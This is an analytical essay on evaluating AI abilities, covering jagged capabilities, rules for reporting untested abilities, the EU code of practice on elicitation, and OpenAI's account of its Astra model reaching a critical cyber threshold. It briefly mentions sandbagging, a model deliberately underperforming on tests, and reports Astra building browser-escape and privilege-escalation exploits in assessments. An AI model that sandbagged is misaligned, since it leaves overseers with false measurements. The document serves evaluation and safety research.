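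Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that strange failures also prove less than they seem to. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that normally recognises images well will mislabel it. Critics have taken these mistakes as proof that the programs never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They also cite a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see.

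The comparison with optical illusions is fair as an argument about ability, but it doesn't make the failures harmless. People rarely meet an optical illusion designed to make them crash a car, whereas an attacker can search for an image that fools a particular program and use it repeatedly. A hospital or railway that depends on the program would need to know about such failures even if they weren't evidence about the program's general intelligence.

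Mitchell is more doubtful about what the successes show. She writes that one human skill can often predict similar skills, but that "this is not the case in the jagged landscape of AI." In one of her examples, a boy named Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190, since size doesn't matter. But when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to simple problems, every model they tested did substantially worse.

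Mitchell also describes a failure that reveals memorisation. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. The date of a problem would hardly matter to a human programmer. She argues that AI researchers should use more of the careful control experiments that psychologists have developed for babies and animals, who, like AI systems, can't explain how they reached an answer.

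### Where the two sides disagree

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Zhou and colleagues on much, and neither group would infer broad ability from a single test. ADeLe's profiles can show that a model is strong in logic and weak in spatial reasoning, rather than reducing it to one number. The two groups disagree about whether human-designed scales can capture what makes a task hard for a machine.

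Evidence may not be able to settle some of this disagreement. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish realists, who think intelligence is one universal capacity, from pluralists, who think it consists of many capacities tied to particular contexts. They argue that the two groups interpret the same results differently. When a model fails, realists tend to see an engineering problem that more data or a larger model will solve, while pluralists tend to see a fundamental mismatch. But the two groups can still compare their predictions about how a model will do on a task it hasn't attempted, then test the model on it.

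Evidence can settle how strongly abilities are correlated. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in translation, while model B scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, A is ahead by 70 to 65. If translation counts three times as much, B is ahead by 67.5 to 60. Chilson and Schwitzgebel worry that the choice of weights is arbitrary. But if A were ahead on both tests, it would be ahead under any weights. They accept that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, so strong correlations would weaken their objection.

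The factor studies suggest that different abilities are fairly strongly correlated across language models, at least on benchmarks. An index based on these correlations also avoids the problem with IQ scores, which rely on correlations found in people. It could still mislead us about a model with an unusual training history, or about tasks unlike those in the benchmarks.

People often predict AI performance poorly, which is some of the best evidence that AI abilities don't follow the human pattern. If they did, people should be better at predicting them. Zhou and colleagues report that, in a study by Carlini, people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly. Vafa and colleagues found that people who had used a language model tended to overestimate how well it would do later, particularly when the model was large and the stakes were high.

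Zhou and colleagues' program did much better than chance using scales that people had designed and levels defined by what people can do. The results aren't directly comparable, because the questions were different and the program had thousands of earlier results to learn from. But they suggest a model's successes follow patterns that people don't notice in ordinary use. Those patterns may be easier to find in language models, which learn mostly from human writing, than in other kinds of AI.

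ADeLe's scale for identifying relevant information may explain the failures on the kiwi problem. The remark about size plausibly raises the problem's demand on that scale, so a model with a low level on it should do worse when the remark is included, as the Apple researchers found. On this view, the failure seems odd when we describe the task as "simple arithmetic" because that description leaves out one of the dimensions. The model's abilities would then be less jagged than they appear.

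Demand profiles can't explain every such case. Two nearly identical wordings of a question would normally get the same ratings, so the method can't predict that a model will answer one correctly and fail the other. Zhou and colleagues say that this sensitivity to wording is one of the limits on their predictions, but that it has decreased in recent models.

The ratings are also based on a particular way of solving the task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe them as the requirements that a fully competent solver has to meet. A model that has memorised the answer to a hard logic problem gets it right without meeting any of the demands on reasoning, and a strange intelligence might have shortcuts that no human rater would think of. The scale for how unusual a question is may reveal some memorised answers, but not a method that nobody has imagined.

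How similar a new task is to the tested ones matters more than either side's general position. For o1, the AUROC in the table falls from 0.82 on familiar tasks to 0.74 on unfamiliar benchmarks, which still consist of written questions. If the railway's model has translated hundreds of French letters well, even Chilson and Schwitzgebel could expect it to translate the next one, since the task is of the same type. Nobody has comparable evidence about how well such scores predict whether a model can redesign a whole timetable, so the railway would do better to give the model details of past bridge closures and check the timetables it produces.

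## How evaluators should describe abilities they have not tested

Until somebody gives the railway's model those past bridge closures, any report on it must either discuss or omit an ability that nobody has tested. Evaluators can follow one of three policies. They can report only what a system has shown. They can treat a dangerous ability as possible until serious attempts to bring it out have failed. Or they can report separately what the system has shown, what it hasn't shown despite a stated amount of effort to bring it out, and what nobody has tested.

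### Reporting only what the system has shown

The best argument for reporting only shown abilities is that other people can check them. If evaluators write that the model translated 46 of 50 letters acceptably, a critic can ask for the letters and mark them again. A claim that the model could run the whole railway with the right harness gives the critic no results to check. Developers have an interest in such claims because customers and investors pay for what a product might do.

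The policy would also limit what critics can claim. A researcher who finds that one old model misreads heart scans has shown only that this model failed that test. The claim that "AI can't read heart scans" goes as far beyond the evidence as the developer's boast does.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that the purpose of evaluation is prediction. When we call a system fit for purpose, we predict that it will do well enough on future tasks, much as a university uses an exam to predict how an applicant will cope with a degree. A report that contains only past results leaves that prediction to the reader. The reader may then assume that the system lacks an ability because the report doesn't mention it, which could be a serious mistake if the ability is dangerous.

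### Treating a dangerous ability as possible

The case for the precautionary policy is that missing a dangerous ability can cost far more than guarding against one that isn't there. Suppose evaluators think the probability that a model has the ability is p. Let M be the cost of missing it and F the cost of needless precautions. If the precautions work, they are worth taking when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

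If missing the ability would do 99 times as much harm as taking needless precautions, evaluators should recommend the precautions whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 1%. Evaluators who are 95% sure that the model lacks the ability should still recommend them, because that leaves a 5% chance that it has the ability.

A buyer is often in the opposite position, because trusting a model that lacks an ability does more harm than rejecting one that has it. If trusting a bad planner would do a railway nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the railway should be at least 90% sure that the model can redesign a timetable before relying on it. So even if a security team and a buyer agree that there is a 5% chance that a model has some ability, that can be enough for the team to act on and far too little for the buyer.

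The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also says in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that identifying dangerous abilities requires testing models at their upper limit, and that good elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating what models can do.

The precautionary policy needs limits. A general model could have any number of dangerous abilities, and nobody can run a serious test for all of them. Evaluators need a reason to suspect a particular ability, such as a weaker model that has already completed half the task. They also need to say in advance how much effort a serious test requires. Without these limits, a developer could never meet the burden of proof.

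### Reporting three separate findings

The three-part policy separates the evidence from the decision. A buyer can look mainly at what the model has shown, while a regulator can look at the untested abilities and decide which need precautions. Neither has to guess whether an ability is missing from the report because the model failed or because nobody tested for it.

A list of untested abilities can never be complete. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. People discover some abilities and odd behaviours only after a system is released. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, and people began giving it prompts that its developers had never thought of. Two researchers later found that it gave nonsensical replies to certain strings, such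 as "SolidGoldMagikarp". Evaluators should therefore list only the untested abilities that matter to the decision, and say why they haven't tested them. Without that explanation, a developer could avoid bad news about a dangerous ability by listing it as untested indefinitely.

How much weight each finding deserves depends on the purpose of the report.

A company buying an AI tool should rely mostly on what the tool has done in conditions like the company's own. If a railway wants only timetable answers, an untested ability to translate adds nothing to the tool's value. The railway should still ask about untested abilities that could cause harm, especially if the tool will have access to passengers' data.

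A record of shown abilities isn't enough to rank intelligence, because the language model and the lookup program would rank equally. The precautionary policy would be no better, because it would give the most credit to whichever system people had tested least. Evaluators should give both systems the same tasks and report a range wherever important tasks remain untested.

Judging danger requires the precautionary policy, but the three-part report is still the best way to present the evidence. Findings of "untested" and "not shown after a month of expert effort" may both leave a risk, but they call for different next steps.

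### What a claim of inability needs

Evaluators who claim that a model can't do something should state whom they were worried about, what they tried, how much room they left for error, and when the claim stops being reliable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of a code for general-purpose AI, covers all four. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, and the European Commission says that this chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk under the AI Act.

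The code requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being evaluated. They must also match the model's expected use, including its tools and scaffolding. How much testing counts as "serious effort" therefore depends on the attacker. A test that covers misuse by a teenager with a chatbot subscription may not cover misuse by a criminal group that can fine-tune the model.

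In its rules on protecting models from theft, the code describes one kind of attacker as the equivalent of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If evaluators used the same description for elicitation, they would have to match about 600 working days of effort, assuming the ten people worked for three months. The code says that 20 working days is an appropriate time for most evaluations, so evaluators would need 30 people to do that much work. They might need fewer because they have better access to the model, but they should explain why they think so.

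The code defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained", which comes close to this report's definition of observable ability. The methods it lists are fine-tuning, prompts, tools, scaffolding and extra computation while the model works. Evaluators should have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that lower the score. They also have to reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could.

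Developers' practice is harder to judge from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers have reported with this part of the code. Its examples include flexible limits on the amount of text a model could use in cyber tests, and pass@5 results in tests related to weapons of mass destruction. A pass@5 result is some evidence about an attacker who makes five attempts, but much weaker evidence about one who can make 300. The code requires developers to give their full reports to the EU's AI Office, but to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders may never learn exactly what the evaluators tried.

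Developers who follow the code normally define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. They must then leave a safety margin for things like weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail. They can consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete half of a set of attack tasks, and better methods later raised the scores of similar models by up to 15 percentage points. The developer should act when the measured score reaches 35%, not 50%. A model that scores 30% would pass by only 5 points, and a new harness that improved its score by 20 points would bring it to 50%. The developer should report this margin as well as the fact that the model passed.

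The code also asks developers to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. For a claim that a model lacks an ability, these might be a better harness, a cheaper method of fine-tuning or the release of the model's weights. It is useful to add an expiry date as well, because people may not notice when one of those conditions is met.

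The code doesn't require outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant, state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the benchmarks reflect the dangerous ability, but it relies on tested abilities to predict untested ones. A new model that scores slightly worse on the benchmarks could still be better at something they don't cover.

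### OpenAI's wording on GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws the software's makers don't know about. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

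On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not "rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this threshold. On 18 August, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets" it.

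By itself, "cannot rule out" is not very informative, because it is true of every model that nobody has tested and of many that people have tested badly. OpenAI made it more informative by explaining that preliminary tests and expert assessments had shown large advances. It also acted on the statement by pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. This is an example of the precautionary policy. If OpenAI had reported only what Astra had shown, it could not have reported a Critical ability for another 25 days.

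The case doesn't prove that the policy is good, because a company that said "cannot rule out" about every model would also have been right about Astra. The phrase is informative only if the company sometimes withholds it, and OpenAI says it assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. Even so, we can't infer from one correct warning how often such warnings are right.

The evidence for the September wording was much stronger. OpenAI worried that Astra might have scored perfectly on ExploitBench because it had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that escaped from a well-protected browser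 and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

These successes show that Astra can build some zero-day exploits. The designation goes further, because its definition refers to "many" systems and flaws of every severity, while OpenAI's two detailed examples are a browser and an operating system. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole. That inference is reasonable, but a three-part report would list the two attacks as shown and the wider claim as inferred from them.

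OpenAI was careful to say that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access", and that its published results come from Daybreak Blue, a version with more cyber access than the default product.

### How academic papers describe what they tested

Many academic papers report much less about their conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large database of publications for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 met their criteria, which included testing a named model on a practical task and reporting a numerical result. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the titles and abstracts, as well as the full text of the 4,766 papers for which they could get it. They checked its work against their own classifications of 231 papers.

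The table shows how many of the full-text papers stated each condition, leaving out papers to which the condition didn't apply.

| Condition | Papers that state it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| When they ran the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies to the model | 1.2% |

Some papers don't identify the model. Gringras and Salahshoor classified the best model in each of 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 as GPT-3.5 or older. Only 207 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others said only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. The problem is probably smaller in leading journals. Ko and colleagues, whom they cite, found that 96.9% of 159 medical papers in such journals gave the model's version, although only about half gave the date of the test.

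Despite these gaps, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. The models tested were often well behind the best available, with a median difference of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

The size of that gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. When a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test was run 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. For the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52. We can be fairly confident that researchers tend to test models behind the frontier, but much less confident about how far behind.

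The disclosure figures are also limited because they come from the quarter of papers with accessible full text, where medicine and education are overrepresented. A paper that doesn't mention tools may have tested the model properly without them. We also can't tell from the audit whether any paper's conclusion would change with a better model or better elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to use models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference.

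They propose a checklist of 13 items, of which three are the minimum: the exact version of the model, whether the paper's claim is about the best available models or a lesser one, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these three would take about two sentences. The date of the test is not among them, but a companion document includes it in the minimum, and they haven't yet reconciled the two versions. The date seems essential for a claim that a model can't do something, because readers need it to judge whether better methods have appeared since the test.

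### Two reports on the railway's model

Suppose the railway hires evaluators for a week. They give the model some letters to translate and details of past bridge closures. A bad report might read:

> The assistant has answered 10,000 questions without a mistake, which shows high intelligence. But its intelligence is narrow, because it has only dealt with timetables. It can't translate, write software or plan a railway, and it poses no security risk.

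A better one, with invented results, might read:

> We tested version 4.2 of the model on 14–18 September 2026, with reasoning on. In the railway's chatbot, it answered 10,000 out of 10,000 timetable questions correctly. Without the chatbot's instructions, it translated 46 of 50 French letters acceptably, according to two translators. It produced no workable timetable for a closed bridge in 60 attempts, using six prompts, a scheduling program and an hour per attempt. Its average success rate on this task with these prompts is below 5% (95% confidence). We did not fine-tune it. The closed-bridge test should be repeated by March 2027, or sooner if the model or harness changes. We have not tested other languages, programming, or finding security flaws in railway software. The last of these should be tested before the model is connected to the railway's network. These results support using the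 model for timetable questions but are too narrow to rank its intelligence.

The bad report infers high intelligence from answers that the lookup program could also have given. It then calls that intelligence narrow, although only the job was narrow. The better report treats the 10,000 answers as evidence that the product does its job, and draws no conclusion about intelligence from them.

"The railway's chatbot can't translate" was a guess, made because no passenger had asked it to. The evaluators removed the chatbot's instructions and asked it to translate. They also report a success rate, so the railway can decide whether about one bad translation in twelve is acceptable.

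The bad report's claim that the model can't plan a railway may be true, but the report gives no reason to believe it. The better report lists what the evaluators tried, so a critic can point out that they didn't try fine-tuning, or that six prompts are not many. A buyer who needs a reliable planner can take the 60 failures as a good reason to look for another model.

Neither set of evaluators has any results on whether the model can find security flaws. The bad report presents this lack of results as reassuring, while the better one says that the ability is untested and recommends a test before the model has a chance to do any damage. The better report needs no safety margin here because it doesn't claim that the model can't find such flaws. If the model found none in a later test, the evaluators would have to say which attackers they had in mind and how close the model came to finding one.

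"The assistant" could mean the chatbot or the model inside it, and either may change soon. If evaluators report the version number, date and test conditions, another team can repeat the test and find out whether the model still fails.
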